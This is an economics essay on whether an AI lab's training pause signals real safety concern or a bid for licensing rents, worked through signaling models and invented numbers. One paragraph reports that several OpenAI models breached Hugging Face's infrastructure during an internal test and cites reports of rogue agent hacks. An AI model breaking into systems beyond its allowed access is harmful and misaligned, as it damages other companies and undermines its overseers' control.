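# Could profits from AI licensing lead a cynical lab to imitate a sincere pause?

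## Why a pause might or might not show that a lab is sincere

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known, and they compete with Google DeepMind and Meta. To train a model, computers adjust a very large number of its internal settings, first on a huge body of text and other data (pretraining) and then by trial and error on tasks that a program can score (reinforcement learning). By the time a finished model goes on sale, the lab is usually working on a stronger one.

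In a pause, a lab stops training more capable models for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. It can keep selling its existing models, so its income continues and it mainly loses ground to rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

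Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows the rate at which capabilities improve without halting training. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators get time to confirm it. Daniel Eth, an AI safety commentator quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 mph. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic did some of each in November 2026. It paused by putting off pretraining its next model until at least January. It also paced its work by adopting a trial rule of waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before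 using that model for research on stronger ones.

People in the industry use "pause" and "pacing" more loosely. OpenAI offered a two-week halt as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a mandatory temporary pause as its first option for pacing.

A stopped training run looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason for it. A sincere lab would accept a net financial loss to reduce the danger it warns of. A strategic lab cares only about its own profit and market position, and pauses only if that pays. Most real labs are presumably mixtures, with founders, investors and researchers wanting different things, but the two pure types make the reasoning easier to follow. Governments and the public cannot see which type they face, but they do see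 that both types issue warnings, and that a lab that warns of danger may be asking for rules that would suit it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not in itself make the sender better or worse off. Such a message can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm, Rayco, that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job when able and be miserable in it when not, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. If instead the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim to be able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

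A strategic lab that expects to benefit from regulation wants the government to think AI is dangerous whether or not it is. Farrell and Rabin observe that listeners generally start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A warning is therefore more credible when the lab that gives it has nothing to gain from being believed.

Talk can still carry some information, for two reasons. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than game theory predicts. They also cite a result from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that when the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, rough messages can be credible even though precise ones cannot. Even a strategic lab wants to avoid a catastrophe, which would destroy its business too. So its warnings may carry some coarse information about danger, but its exact estimates of the risk, or of how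 strict the rules should be, deserve heavy discounting. Talk can hardly convey the lab's motive, because every lab would like to pass for a sincere one. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, likewise argues that AI companies' explicit ethical commitments cannot by themselves signal ethical intent.

The alternative is a costly signal, an action that informs others because it would cost one kind of actor more than it is worth to them. The standard example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Half of a pool of workers, say, are able and produce 2 units of value for an employer, while the other half produce 1. The employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Workers can study for a degree, which in Spence's model teaches them nothing useful but takes effort and money. A degree of length *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2.

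Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a long enough degree and 1 to everyone else. A worker without the degree keeps 1. What a worker with the degree keeps, after subtracting the cost of study, depends on how long a degree the employer requires:

| Length of degree required | Less able worker keeps | Able worker keeps | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | The able; the less able lose nothing by copying them |
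| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the able |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | Nobody |

At a length of 1.5, the less able worker gets 1 without the degree and 0.5 with it, so he skips it. The able worker gets 1.25 with the degree and 1 without it, so he takes it. The employer's belief that only able workers have degrees is therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to change what they do. Economists call a stable outcome like this an equilibrium, and this one is a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently and their actions reveal their type. Any length between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

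In a pooling equilibrium both types act alike, so the action reveals nothing. Suppose employers come to treat a short degree, of length 0.4, as a basic requirement. They pay 1.5, the average value of all workers, to those who have it and 1 to those who do not. The less able worker keeps 1.1 with the degree and only 1 without it, so everyone studies. Spence also describes a pooling equilibrium in which nobody studies. In a semi-separating equilibrium, which falls between separation and pooling, all the able workers and some of the less able take the degree, so having one makes it more likely, but not certain, that a worker is able.

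Two details of Spence's paper bear directly on AI labs. The first is in the last row of the table, where Spence supposes that degrees come only in lengths of 1 and 3. Less able workers would get the short degree too, and the long one takes more effort than it is worth, even for able workers. So no available degree can show which workers are able, even though able workers find study easier.

Spence also finds that education could never convey useful information if study cost both groups the same. Pauses look like that case, because six weeks without training costs a strategic lab about as much as it costs a sincere lab of the same size. A pause can therefore distinguish them only if they differ in what they get for their money. A sincere lab values the safety gained and would pay for it even if no rule ever followed, whereas a strategic lab counts only its profit.

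### What a rule can be worth to the firms inside it

A lab that gives up profit by pausing can get it back through regulation. In a hypothetical beach town, anyone may sell ice cream from a van, and twenty vans each make a profit of $20,000 a summer. After some cases of food poisoning, the council decides that only five inspected and licensed vans may trade. With less competition, each of the five now makes $100,000. The additional $80,000 a year is a regulatory rent, the extra profit a firm earns because rules keep competitors out or raise their costs. If a van's owner discounts the future at 10 percent a year and expects the licence to last indefinitely, the rent has a present value of $800,000, which is the lump sum that would be worth as much today as the whole stream of future payments.

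Before the council acts, one owner shuts for a summer and tells the local paper that ice cream vans are a danger to children. The owner may be sincere. But suppose the closure makes the council 10 percentage points more likely to bring in licences, and the owner is sure of getting one. The expected gain is then $80,000, against $20,000 in lost takings each summer. An owner who cared nothing about children would close too, and would still come out ahead after three summers. To prove good faith, an honest owner would have to stay shut for more than four. An owner whose savings run out after two can't stay shut long enough to convince a sceptical council.

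Food poisoning may be a real problem in this town, and licensing may be the right answer to it, but the five licence holders collect the extra profits either way. An owner's potential gain from the rules doesn't show that the warning was false. It only means that the closure is no longer evidence of good faith.

The equivalent in AI would be a licensed oligopoly, a market in which only a few firms hold the government permission needed to build or sell frontier models. A strategic lab that pauses to pass for a sincere one is mimicking it, as the cynical van owner does. A pause separates sincere labs from strategic ones only if it costs more than the regulatory rent that a strategic lab could expect to gain by pausing. If that rent is very large, no pause that a lab can afford will cost enough, and a sincere lab cannot prove its sincerity by pausing.

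Rosenstock raises a version of the second worry, noting that developers can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, while expensive ones "might be incompatible with competitive success." The ice cream numbers are invented. Whether the argument holds depends on how much a pause actually costs, how much it influences the government, and how much a lab gains from operating under the rules.

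### Motive, danger and the cost of compliance

A lab might pause because it has seen something alarming, so a pause can be evidence of danger without showing that the lab is sincere. In the short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, Anthropic halts, unconfirmed reports circulate that safety measures were failing on a new model, and the narrator wonders what Amodei saw. But even a lab with no concern for the public would want to stop and fix a model that breaks into other companies' computers, because such a model leads to lawsuits and frightens customers. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 followed an episode of this sort, in which several of its models breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. The halt is decent evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but a strategic lab might well have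 done the same.

Amodei said that Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern of one. If so, damage control is a weaker explanation for the delay, and the lab's motive matters more.

A pause can also show how cheaply a lab could comply with strict rules. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, studies firms that have an advantage in using a cleaner but more expensive technology. They do more than the law requires to show an imperfectly informed government that compliance is cheap, and the government responds by toughening the law. An AI lab with a large safety staff and good security could likewise pause to show that a firm can meet a demanding standard and stay in business, knowing that its rivals would find the standard harder to meet. The regulator would get accurate and useful information, even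 though the lab had paused for profit.

How much a lab's sincerity matters depends on what the government is trying to decide. Whether to regulate at all depends mainly on how great the danger is and what compliance would cost, and a self-interested lab can provide useful information about both. Motive matters more when officials must decide how far to let a lab shape the rules, or whether to trust its promises where nobody can check them. So a pause can be useful to a regulator even if it doesn't prove that the lab is sincere.

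### Why the question became practical in 2026

This problem was largely hypothetical until 2026, because no leading lab had both stopped training over safety and asked for binding limits on its industry. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. OpenAI disclosed its halt in August, and Anthropic revealed soon afterwards that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Alongside Anthropic's November delay, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part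 2*, built around risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed. Those headings don't include a cap on the number of labs, but fixed compliance costs would burden a newcomer more than a company of Anthropic's size.

Anthropic raised $81 billion on November 19 in the largest stock market listing on record, eleven days before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Critics had already accused the signatories of the July letter of virtue signalling and of trying to bend regulation to the industry's benefit, known as regulatory capture. Another complaint, reported in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

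## When a pause separates the two kinds of lab

A strategic lab that is thinking about a pause has a simple sum to do. The pause costs it C, which covers the sales it loses because its next model arrives late and the customers and researchers who leave for rivals, less anything it earns by putting the idle chips to other work. Against that, the pause may help to bring in licensing. Let R be the regulatory rent that licensing would bring the lab, valued as a lump sum today. Let q be the rise in the chance of licensing that the pause causes. The pause then earns the lab qR on average, and a strategic lab pauses if

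qR > C

Here q is only the increase in the chance of licensing that the pause causes. If licensing already had a 40 percent chance and the pause raises it to 60 percent, q is 0.2. The pause is also worth less to the lab if a cheaper method would achieve some of the same increase. If a little lobbying would have raised the chance to 55 percent at almost no cost, the pause adds only 5 points more.

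A sincere lab would collect the same rent if licensing came, whether or not it wanted the money. It also cares about the safety that the pause buys, and would give up V to get it. So it pauses if

qR + V > C

For a pause to tell the labs apart, the strategic lab must decline it and the sincere lab must go ahead. That requires

qR < C < qR + V

Both labs take a pause that costs less than qR, and neither takes one that costs more than qR + V. Between those two costs, only the sincere lab pauses. A larger rent R raises both ends of this range but leaves its width at V, so a sincere lab has to lose more money to distinguish itself from a cynical one.

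In these formulas, q is the government's reaction to a pause it believes is sincere. A government that expects mimicry will react less, which changes what a strategic lab can gain.

The same condition is standard in work on signals, and *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) and *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) state versions of it. The closest match to qR comes from military strategy. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) consider a state that spends money, for example on mobilising troops, to show a rival that it would fight for a territory. A state that would in fact back down could spend the money too. To rule that out, the spending must equal the chance that a convincing show would deter the rival, multiplied by what the territory is worth to the state that would back down. If the chance is 0.4 and the territory is worth 0.8, the state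 must spend 0.32.

Sawada and colleagues also find that a resolute state spends exactly that amount, since anything more is waste. For the same reason, a sincere lab will want the cheapest pause that works, which costs just over qR. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish that from a pause that costs just under qR.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell the two kinds of lab apart if they don't know qR. Suppose V is 20 and outsiders know only that qR is between 10 and 50. A pause must cost more than 50 to rule out mimicry across that whole range. But if qR is actually 10, a sincere lab won't pay more than 30, so it will either not pause or pause without convincing a careful sceptic.

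### What the lab can afford

The lab also has to survive the pause. Let A be the largest loss it can take and still carry on as an independent company. A pause can separate the two kinds of lab only if C ≤ A as well. If qR ≥ A, a strategic lab would be willing to make any pause that the lab can afford, so no affordable pause proves sincerity.

Rosenstock attaches the same proviso to costly signals from AI developers. Some signals are hard to fake because only the right kind of sender can produce them. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows agility that a slow gazelle lacks. But any lab can stop a training run, so a pause has to rely on its cost to be credible. Rosenstock accepts cost as a substitute "so long as the cost is not too burdensome to honest signalers".

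The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the condition behaves. A lab is worth 100, in billions of dollars or any other unit. It can survive a loss of 50, and if it is sincere, it would pay 20 for the safety that a pause provides.

In a mild political climate, licensing would be worth 60 to the lab and a pause would raise the chance of licensing by 0.2, so the expected rent is 12. In a more favourable climate, licensing would be worth 200, perhaps because the rules would leave only two or three sellers, and a pause would raise the chance by 0.3, so the expected rent is 60. The table shows the overall gain or loss for each kind of lab, with V counted as a gain to the sincere lab.

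| Cost of the pause | Strategic lab, expected rent 12 | Sincere lab, expected rent 12 | Strategic lab, expected rent 60 | Sincere lab, expected rent 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +4 | +24 | +52 | +72 |
| 20 | −8 | +12 | +40 | +60 |
| 40 | −28 | −8 | +20 | +40 |
| 50 (the most it can afford) | −38 | −18 | +10 | +30 |

With an expected rent of 12, a pause separates the sincere lab from the strategic one if it costs between 12 and 32. If it costs 20, for example, the strategic lab would lose 8 by pausing, while the sincere lab would still think it worthwhile. With an expected rent of 60, the pause would have to cost between 60 and 80, but a cost of 50 would already bankrupt the lab. At that rent, a pause costing 20 would leave the strategic lab 40 ahead, so the cost of a pause alone doesn't show whether a lab is sincere.

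In a middle case, licensing is worth 200 but the pause raises its chance by only 0.2, so the expected rent is 40. Pauses that cost between 40 and 60 would separate the two kinds of lab, but the lab can bear a cost of only up to 50. A sincere lab could still prove itself, but it would come close to ruin.

A lab's size doesn't help much in telling the two kinds apart, because a lab twice as large can probably bear twice the loss but also stands to collect a larger share of the rent. Whether a lab expects to qualify for a license matters more. Licensing would harm a small lab that couldn't meet the requirements, so its R is negative and its pause can't be a bid for rent. Such a lab can prove its good faith by giving up little. Unfortunately, its pause would also have the least influence on the government and do the least to reduce the danger.

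Economists have found similar results in models where signals have a ceiling. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, find that in a broad class of models all but the highest types separate, so full separation may not exist. Han and Sam (2024), in *Multidimensional Signaling with a Resource Constraint*, give every worker the same limited budget of time or money to spend on two kinds of credential. Workers above a certain ability all put the whole budget into the same credential, so employers can't tell them apart. With only two kinds of lab, both can end up at the ceiling.

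Sawada and colleagues study how signaling changes as the ceiling on the signal falls. Their signal is a state's public threat to fight, which embarrasses the state at home and abroad only if a rival challenges it and it backs down. If a state can expose itself to enough embarrassment, either bluffing isn't worthwhile or the state would rather fight than back down. With a somewhat lower limit, resolute states make the largest threat they can and irresolute ones sometimes copy them. Lower still, both always make that threat and the rival learns nothing. The middle case, a semi-separating equilibrium, suggests that an AI lab near its limit could still send a partly informative signal. Ropero, in *Selecting a pooling equilibrium in a signaling game*, adds that when signals are capped or put little burden on the sender, several pooling equilibria can exist at once, and the usual tests for ruling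 out implausible equilibria don't always narrow them down.

A larger rent makes the ceiling bind sooner. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) examines how much of the benefit of being recognised a sender gives up to get recognised. On a standard assumption about costs, that share doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In the textbook case it is half, so doubling the prize doubles what the sender must give up. The paper also models a contest for a limited number of prizes, in which more candidates or fewer prizes mean more waste. In one version with a single prize, three candidates use up two-thirds of the benefit and ten use up nine-tenths. These fractions don't carry over to labs, because the paper's better candidates find the signal easier to send, whereas labs differ in what they value. The direction probably does carry over. If a government gave a few licences to the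 labs that looked most sincere, labs would have to give up more to look sincere, while A stayed the same.

### A long pause can forfeit the rent

So far R has been a fixed sum that the lab collects if licensing comes. That overstates what a strategic lab can expect from pausing, because a lab that stops training falls behind, and one that falls far enough behind may not get a licence. Except where a source is cited, the extensions from here on are simple algebra on the condition above, not published results, and their numbers are invented too.

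Suppose that the lab is L months ahead of the best firm that would miss out on a licence, and that its expected rent shrinks in a straight line to zero as it uses up that lead. After a pause of T months, the expected rent is qR(1 − T/L). If the pause costs c a month, a strategic lab pauses only if

qR(1 − T/L) > cT

Collecting the terms in T gives a longest pause that is worth mimicking:

T* = qR·L / (cL + qR)

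With a 12-month lead and a cost of 2 a month, T* is 4 months if the expected rent is 12 and about 8.6 months if it is 60.

| Length of pause | Strategic lab, expected rent 12 at the start | Strategic lab, expected rent 60 at the start | Sincere lab, expected rent 60 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | +6 | +46 | +66 |
| 4 months | 0 | +32 | +52 |
| 6 months | −6 | +18 | +38 |
| 9 months | −15 | −3 | +17 |
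| 12 months | −24 | −24 | −4 |

With an expected rent of 60, no affordable pause separated the two kinds of lab when the rent was fixed. When the rent shrinks during the pause, a nine-month pause does separate them, and it costs only 18 in direct losses, well within the 50 that the lab can bear. Pausing that long also makes a strategic lab forgo three-quarters of the rent, which helps deter it from imitating the pause but can't bankrupt it, because it never had that money.

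T* is always shorter than L, however large the rent. A pause as long as the lead would therefore separate a sincere lab from any strategic one, provided the sincere lab could afford the pause and was still willing to make it. In the example, the sincere lab would pause for up to about 11.4 months. A lab that could lose only 15 would run out of money after 7.5 months, too early to convince anyone.

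The relevant lead, L, is usually longer than the gap between neighbouring labs, which Amodei has put at a few months in most cases. If the government issues five licences, the leader can drop to fifth place and keep its licence, so L is its lead over the sixth firm. If L is 36 months, T* for the larger rent rises to about 16 months, at a direct cost of nearly 33, which the lab can still just about manage.

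This solution fails entirely if pausing doesn't put the lab's license at risk. A law might license every company that had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date. A lab that had already qualified could then fall behind without losing its license, so the original condition would apply again. With an expected rent of 60, a pause would have to last 30 months and cost 60 to separate the two kinds of lab.

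Early legislation causes a similar problem even when the lead matters. Suppose that a lab announces a one-year pause and lawmakers settle the question after two months. A strategic lab can then resume, having spent 4 and kept five-sixths of its expected rent, for a net gain of 46. If it promised to pause only until rules were in place, it can resume without breaking its promise, because the pause ends with the event it wanted. Its conduct after the law passes is therefore better evidence of its motives than its conduct before. The rent might even grow during a pause, if officials favoured the pausing lab when they chose the licence holders.

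A sincere lab may also have reasons to end a pause early. It may think the world is safer with a careful company in front, so that a long pause loses some of the safety it was meant to provide. Suppose V shrinks linearly at the same rate as the rent. When the expected rent is 60, the sincere lab will now pause for at most 9.2 months, while a strategic lab will pause for up to 8.6. No lab could time a pause accurately enough to fall within that gap of about twenty days, especially when every number is a guess. So a lab that sincerely believes safety requires a lead will find it much harder to show that it is sincere.

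### Rivals collect the rent without pausing

Licensing would benefit every firm that gets a licence, including those that never paused. A strategic lab would therefore prefer that another lab pause to bring it about.

Suppose that four strategic labs each expect a rent of 12, that a pause by any one of them is enough to produce the whole rise in the chance of licensing, and that a pause costs 8. The lab that pauses comes out 4 ahead, and each of the others comes out 12 ahead. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In one stable outcome, a single lab pauses and the others wait. In another, each lab pauses with a probability of about 13 percent, at which pausing and waiting are equally profitable on average. The chance that at least one lab pauses is then only 42 percent, whereas a lab alone in the industry would certainly pause.

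Free riding therefore makes mimicry rarer than the basic condition implies, which makes a pause better evidence of sincerity. If a sincere lab always pauses and a strategic lab pauses one time in eight, an observer who started with even odds should be 89 percent confident that a pausing lab is sincere. In this example the pause costs 8 and the expected rent is 12, so under the basic condition alone a pause would not be evidence of sincerity.

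But the 89 percent figure depends on labs acting without knowing who will go first. If the whole industry expects one particular lab to volunteer, because it loses least by pausing or gains most from the rules, its pause is no evidence of sincerity. Sincere labs can also free ride, since they get the rules and much of the safety whichever lab pauses, so failing to pause does not show that a lab is strategic.

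A lab's incentive to pause first depends on the part of the rent it doesn't have to share. It may earn this private rent because officials copy its procedures into the rules or because customers trust it more. If another lab is going to pause anyway, the private rent is all a lab can gain by going first. With q at 0.2, a private rent of 20 is worth 4, which won't cover a pause that costs 8, but a private rent of 50 is worth 10, which will. The most likely source of such a rent is rules that suit one lab's existing practices, as in Denicolò's overcompliance model. In that model, the signal is fully informative only when the gain from regulation exceeds the cost of the signal for just one of the two types of firm.

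### A joint pause costs less and so signals less

A lab that pauses alone delays its own improvements and loses ground to its rivals. When all the leading labs pause together, they still delay their improvements but mostly avoid losing ground.

Suppose that 1.5 of the monthly cost of 2 comes from lost ground and 0.5 from delay. A lab that pauses alone for six months then bears a cost of 12 and gives up half of its expected rent. If that rent starts at 12, the table shows that a strategic lab loses 6 by pausing, so the pause separates the two kinds of lab. If every lab pauses for the same six months, each bears only the delay cost of 3, because none loses ground to the others. A strategic lab now gains 9 by joining, so joining is no evidence that a lab is sincere, although pausing alone would be good evidence.

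A gradual joint slowdown requires even less sacrifice. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* draws on nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its central limits. The paper proposes that labs lengthen the time between frontier releases by a small amount at each step. No lab loses much ground to the others, and the labs can shorten the intervals again if an outsider doesn't slow down. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but joining then reveals much less about whether a lab is sincere, because it gives up so little.

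The leading lab gives up the least in a joint pause, because the pause freezes the ranking and lets it sell the best model for longer than it otherwise would have. Its C might even be negative. So the leader's call for everyone to stop is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same call from a lab in fourth place, which would give up its chance to catch up. A lab that offers to pause if others do gives up nothing until somebody accepts.

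A joint pause can still reduce danger, probably more than a solo pause would, because nobody races ahead in the meantime. It may also do more to bring about licensing, or less if a voluntary halt persuades lawmakers that no law is needed. Refusing to join could reveal more about a lab than joining does. If strategic labs also give up little and profit by joining, a lab that stays out probably expects the rules to hurt it or doubts that the others will keep their word.

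### Investors can pay for the pause

A lab may be able to pause even if it can't afford to on its own. If licensing would produce a large rent, investors may be willing to fund the pause in return for a share of that rent.

In the example where licensing is worth 200 and the pause raises its chance by 0.3, suppose that there would be no chance of licensing without the pause. An investor could hand over 30 today for a promise of 100 out of the rent if licensing comes. The promise is worth 30 on average, so the investor breaks even. The lab can now spend 80 instead of 50, and the pauses that cost between 60 and 80, which were out of reach, become possible. More generally, if investors will advance a fraction *f* of the expected rent, some affordable pause separates the two kinds of lab whenever

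(1 − *f*)qR < A

If investors would advance the full rent, a sincere lab could afford a convincing pause whatever the size of the rent. It would need to cover only its net loss, which is close to zero for a pause that is only just convincing. The bleakest result, that no affordable pause can prove sincerity, therefore depends on investors being unwilling to lend against the rent.

A lab may well struggle to raise money against future licensing profits. Investors would be paid only if a legislature acts, and from a profit that the law might later tax or cap. Raising the money openly would also reveal what the lab hoped to gain. Investors would be helping mimics too, since a strategic lab that expected a rent of 60 from a pause costing 55, but couldn't survive the loss alone, could now pause with their money.

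Investors can also lower A. A founder may be willing to lose money for safety when the board and shareholders are not. If these two groups can block any unprofitable pause, the lab will make only pauses with qR greater than C, which a strategic lab would also make. For a company with outside owners, A is better understood as the largest loss that those in control could impose and still keep control.

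If a lab is listed on a stock market, outsiders can see how its share price responds to a pause. If the shares rise on the news, investors may think the pause is profitable, and the lab will find it harder to show that it is sincere. If they fall sharply, investors probably think the cost exceeds the expected rent. This evidence is rough, because news of a pause can also lead investors to think that the lab has a very strong model or a serious fault, and other news arrives on the same day.

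### Rules fixed before the facts are in

Everything above assumes that a lab knows what it would be signalling when it decides whether to pause. Sawada and colleagues show that much changes if the sender has to choose before it knows. Suppose a state passes a law fixing which costly action it will take in which circumstances, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. It then can't pick whichever action makes it look best once the dispute arises. The action no longer has to be costly enough to deter imitation, so the smallest visible one is enough. Sawada and colleagues give the American DEFCON scale, which ties levels of military alert to prepared actions, as a partial example.

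*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) illustrates the general idea with an organisation that handles complaints. Its backers can see only whether it dismisses a complaint or pays for a remedy, and they may punish it if they think it decided wrongly. If it decides case by case, it always dismisses. If it can bind itself to a procedure in advance, it will sometimes remedy valid complaints, and the backers then have more reason to believe it when it dismisses one.

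A lab could similarly bind itself, before training a model, to stop for a month if the model failed a named test run by an outside body. A pause under that rule would be good evidence that the model had failed, even though a month's delay would do the lab little harm. But while the lab would make the commitment before knowing the test result, it would already know whether it was sincere. A strategic lab could adopt the same rule to look responsible, so the pause would be very little evidence of the lab's motive.

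## Economic models in which firms pay to bring on regulation

So far, q (the government's reaction to a pause) has been a fixed number. In Denicolò's model of firms that do more than the law requires, the reaction depends on how much mimicry the government expects, and the firm takes that into account.

### Two firms and a hidden cost

Denicolò models an industry with two firms, here called Alder and Birch. Both can make their product with a dirty technology, which harms other people, or with a clean one, which costs more. They are equally efficient with the dirty technology, but Alder is better at using the clean one, perhaps because it owns patents. The clean technology may be cheap or expensive. Both firms know which, but the government doesn't.

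The game lasts two periods. There is no rule in the first, and Alder chooses its technology while Birch and the government observe. The firms then compete and take their profits. At the start of the second period, the government decides whether to make both firms use the clean technology, and they compete again. Without a rule, both would use the dirty technology in the second period because it is more profitable. The government is benevolent, meaning that it picks the policy with the highest total of customer benefits and firms' profits, minus the harm. It can't commit to a policy in advance.

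Birch has no real choices to make. A rule would hurt it, so it would say the clean technology was expensive whether or not it was, and nobody would believe it. It keeps using the dirty technology in the first period.

Denicolò makes three assumptions. First, Alder gains from the rule whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, because the rule raises Birch's costs by more than its own. If Alder gained only when the technology was cheap, it would have no reason to lie and the government could just ask it. Second, the rule helps society if the technology is cheap but harms it otherwise, so the government needs to find out which is true. Third, the government starts out pessimistic and would not regulate without new evidence. If it already planned to regulate, Alder would have no reason to spend money persuading it.

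Alder can supply evidence by going clean early at its own expense. Let N be its profit in a period when both firms are dirty, S its profit when it alone is clean, and M its profit when a rule makes both clean. Let z be the chance that the government regulates after seeing Alder go clean, and δ the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period ones. Alder's gain from signalling is

Φ = zδ(M − N) − (N − S)

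This is the earlier expression, qR − C, in different notation. The rule is worth δ(M − N) to Alder, and going clean early costs it N − S.

For any given z, Φ is larger when the clean technology is cheap, because Alder then loses less by going clean alone and earns more under the rule. This is the single-crossing condition, and it corresponds to Spence's assumption that studying is easier for more able workers.

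The outcome depends on δ, which can be greater than 1 because the second period can last longer than the first. If δ is low, Alder stays dirty whatever the technology costs, and no rule follows. In a middle range, there is a separating equilibrium in which Alder goes clean only if the technology is cheap, and the government regulates only if it sees Alder go clean. If δ is high, Alder would go clean even with expensive technology, as long as a rule was certain to follow.

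In Denicolò's example, the two firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. The table uses his formulas, with profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 when both are dirty.

| | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's profit when it alone is clean | 100 | 56.3 |
| Alder's profit under a rule | 156.3 | 126.6 |
| Birch's profit under a rule | 25 | 14.1 |

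When the technology is cheap, going clean early costs Alder nothing, so Alder does it however little it cares about the future. When the technology is expensive, Alder gives up 43.8 in the first period to gain 26.6 times δ in the second, so mimicry is profitable when δ exceeds 1.65. In this example, the harm from each dirty unit has to be between about 11 and 24 percent of the highest price any customer would pay, because the government would never want the rule if the harm were lower and would always want it if the harm were higher.

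Denicolò's other example is closer to licensing. Alder has the market to itself in the first period, and Birch can pay a fixed cost to enter in the second. Entry is worthwhile if Birch can use the dirty technology, but not if a rule makes it use the clean one. By going clean early, Alder can get the government to impose that rule and keep Birch out. If the clean technology is cheap, Alder does this when δ is above 0.73. If it is expensive, Alder starts to mimic only when δ is above 3.71, because it sacrifices more and gains less from remaining a monopolist.

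For an AI lab, δ could be far above these levels. If a lab pauses for six months and the resulting rules last ten years, δ is about 13 at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. A frontier lab's profits won't match those of Denicolò's firms, and it may lose much more per month. But when a short pause brings long protection, mimicry is likely to be profitable.

Denicolò also considers a firm that can't return to the dirty technology after switching. Signalling then costs more, because the firm would be stuck with the expensive technology if no regulation followed. Mimicry therefore requires a higher δ. A lab can restart training whenever it likes, so a fake pause is cheaper than a fake conversion to clean technology.

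### What the government learns when mimicry pays

Denicolò shows that a signal isn't necessarily worthless when a mimic can profit from sending it, because that profit depends on the government believing the signal.

Suppose that the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the clean technology is cheap, and would regulate only if it thought the chance was at least 50 percent. In 100 industries like Alder and Birch's, the technology is cheap in 20, and Alder goes clean in all of those. If Alder also went clean in the other 80, the government would learn nothing and wouldn't regulate, so the mimics would have wasted their money. If Alder never mimicked, the government would take going clean as proof that the technology was cheap and would always regulate in response, so mimicry would pay.

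The stable outcome is in between. If x is the share of the 80 in which Alder mimics, then the chance that a clean Alder has cheap technology is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x)

This equals 0.5 when x is 0.25, so Alder mimics in 20 of the 80 industries. The government sees 40 clean Alders, 20 of them genuine, and is exactly undecided about whether to regulate.

Because the government is undecided, it can regulate some of the time. If it regulated too often, every Alder would mimic, and if it regulated too rarely, none would. In the example with the table, a mimic breaks even when z, the probability of regulation, is 1.65/δ. With δ at 3.3, the government regulates half the time, and a mimic gives up 43.8 and gets back the same amount on average. An Alder with cheap technology still comes out ahead, so it always sends the signal. This is a semi-separating equilibrium.

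The signal is still informative, though less than it would be without the mimicry. Seeing Alder go clean raises the government's estimate of the chance that the technology is cheap from 20 percent to 50 percent.

The share of mimics depends only on the government's initial belief and on the belief at which it would regulate, so a larger rent δ doesn't draw in more mimics. It makes the government respond less often. With δ at 13, the government regulates after only about 13 percent of signals, but its belief after seeing one is still 50 percent. On this reasoning, no rent is large enough to make the signal uninformative. But once mimicry is profitable, the government's belief also never rises above 50 percent, however much profit the genuine firm gives up to send the signal.

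With z at one half, the government regulates 10 of the 20 industries where a rule would do good and 10 of the 20 where Alder is mimicking and a rule does harm. At a belief of exactly 50 percent that a rule would do good, the expected good and harm cancel out, so in the second period society does no better on average than if the government had ignored the signal. Denicolò calls the mimics' wasted effort "over-overcompliance".

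The odds that the government regulates are better read as the firm's uncertainty about whether it can persuade a legislature, since governments don't choose laws at random or calculate how often to refuse a mimic. For the outcome to be stable, firms must also estimate those odds realistically. A firm that overrates its influence on lawmakers will mimic too often, and a government that takes every signal at face value will attract many mimics.

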